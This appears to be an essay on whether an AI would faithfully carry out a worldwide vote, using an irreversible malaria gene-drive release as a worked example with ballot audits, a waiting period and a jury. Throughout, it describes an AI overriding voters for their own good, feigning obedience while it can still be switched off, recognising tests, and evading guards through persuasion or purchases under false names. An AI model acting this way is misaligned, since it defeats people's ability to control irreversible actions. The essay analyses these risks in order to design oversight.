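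Even complete loyalty to humanity leaves open whether the AI should follow what people ask for or what they want. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A because he wrongly believes it holds the diamond he wants. Yudkowsky calls the request Fred's *decision* and the wish for the diamond his *volition*. Under coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would follow what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. A weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might then lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky thinks direct voting is a bad idea while people's decisions conflict with their volitions, though he expects votes to count for more as people grow wiser.

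An AI built on this plan could verify a world vote, accept that the count was perfect, and still do something else for the voters' own good. It might be right, but nobody could distinguish this from disobedience, because the checkers couldn't follow its reasoning. Yudkowsky wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested, although he thinks different precautions apply to AI. Arbital presents the plan as one for builders who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated targets. Without that confidence, it would be safer for the AI to follow the voters' decision, with a right to object and ask again before it acts.

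### An AI that does not

Greater intelligence wouldn't by itself make an AI want to obey. Almost any level of ability could in principle go with almost any goal, so an AI might understand the result of a vote perfectly and not care about it. Verifying the vote would then prove what people asked for, but not that the AI obeyed.

That proof still has some value. If the AI visibly broke the instruction, neither it nor its operator could claim that the public had wanted this, and people would have clear grounds to stop it. But the proof only helps if people are still able to stop the AI. A voting system with strong software independence lets officials determine the right winner from the paper records, whereas people could recover from a disobedient AI only by switching it off or replacing it.

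People would also struggle to tell whether their AI wanted to escape control. An AI that did would have good reason to obey while people could still switch it off, and current models already recognise many tests. A hundred faithfully executed votes would be weak evidence of how the AI would act on the first vote that threatened its plans.

Smaller instructions would reduce the danger. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, distinguishes a *genie*, which carries out one command and waits for the next, from a *sovereign*, which acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be long-range. Either might describe its plans before acting. If people voted on one command at a time, they could use each pause to compare what the AI did with what they asked, and withhold the next command if they were unhappy. The summary adds that the distinction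 between the two is not sharp. A genie told to "end malaria" might act on its own for years before it paused.

### A world vote on one instruction

Suppose the world votes on whether an AI should wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria by releasing a *gene drive*, a genetic change that spreads through a wild population. Once the drive has spread, nobody can recall it. Four billion people mark paper ballots by hand, and officials report 52% for yes, a lead of 160 million votes.

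With a risk limit of 5%, ballot polling takes about 3,700 ballots on average. But a 1 in 20 chance of letting a wrong outcome stand is far too high for an act that nobody can undo. The sample grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$, so a risk limit of one in a million takes about 17,300 ballots. At two minutes per ballot, a hundred teams could read them in six hours, although fetching them from all over the world would take much longer.

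The paper ballots would then be a bigger worry than the sampling. If the true result was a tie, someone had to change 80 million no votes to yes to produce the reported lead. A single government that counted 250 million ballots could do this by swapping enough of them to show 90% for yes when only 58% of its voters had chosen it. The audit would confirm the wrong result because the swapped ballots would match the tallies.

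One defence is to require that "yes" still wins when any one country's ballots are left out. Without that country, "no" leads by 40 million votes, so the instruction fails. The rule would sometimes block an honest result, when one large country really was nearly unanimous, but that seems acceptable for an irreversible act.

The instruction takes effect only after a waiting period of 90 days:

1. In the first 10 days, officials publish the tallies and the ballot manifest, and observers around the world keep copies.
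2. By day 40, officials roll dice, auditors read the sample, and inspectors check the voter lists and the custody of the ballots.
3. By day 70, the AI publishes its plan, including how it interprets the instruction, and biologists look for faults.
4. By day 90, a jury of 1,000 people drawn by lot approves or rejects the plan.

If any step is incomplete, the AI leaves the mosquitoes alone. Yudkowsky considered a similar last check, in which a "Last Judge" would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. He worried that this would let people from the past veto the future, since someone from 1800 would have been horrified by much of the America of 2000. The worry is less serious here because the jury judges one plan and people can vote again.

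It should be easier to stop the release than to start it. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to be cautious about a yes and to listen carefully for a no. Any one of several independent bodies could pause the clock by publishing evidence of a fault. But malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, and a body that opposed the release could keep delaying it with new objections, so each pause might lapse after 30 days unless most of the other bodies agreed to extend it.

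A sincere AI could also use the waiting period to object. If it knows, for example, that the drive would spread to a harmless species, and the voters could not have known this, it should publish the evidence and ask for a new vote. It should be able to do this only once for each instruction, because otherwise it could keep asking until it got the answer it preferred.

The waiting period has to cover preparations as well as the release. If the AI bred the altered mosquitoes while the auditors were still working, a few that escaped could have the same effect as a deliberate release. But the waiting period is an instruction too, and only an AI that already obeys will respect it. Any other AI has to be physically prevented from acting early, for instance by people controlling every laboratory that could make the insects. An AI more capable than its guards might persuade one of them to help, or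 order the parts from several companies under false names. If it released the mosquitoes on day 12, the auditors might still discover on day 40 that the world had voted no, but that would be too late to prevent the release.
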